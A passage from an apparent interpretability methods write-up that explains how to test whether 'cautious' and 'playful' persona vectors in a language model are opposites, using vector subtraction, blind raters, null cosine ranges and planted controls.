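6. Test the prediction about behaviour. Use prompts on which the model is playful about half the time, so that playfulness can rise or fall. Subtract the cautious vector and ask raters who don't know which answers were steered to score them. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that subtracting a trait's vector is easiest when two traits are unrelated or opposed. A fall in caution therefore wouldn't distinguish between these cases, but a rise in playfulness would support opposition. The rise should exceed the effect of subtracting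 vectors for unrelated personas that disturb neutral text equally.

If the cosines of 0.44 and 0 lie within the range of the null data, and subtracting the cautious vector makes the model no more playful than the controls do, we would conclude that the two personas are different but not opposite. They only look opposite relative to the average of these 40 personas.

If the cosine with the default assistant as baseline had instead been -0.6, well outside the null range, and subtracting caution had increased playfulness, the researcher could call the personas opposites in this model, at this layer and for these kinds of question. If the cosine alone had supported the claim, they could say that the activations move in opposite directions, but not that this opposition affects behaviour. If the pipeline had failed to recover the planted opposites, they could not tell whether the personas were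 opposites.
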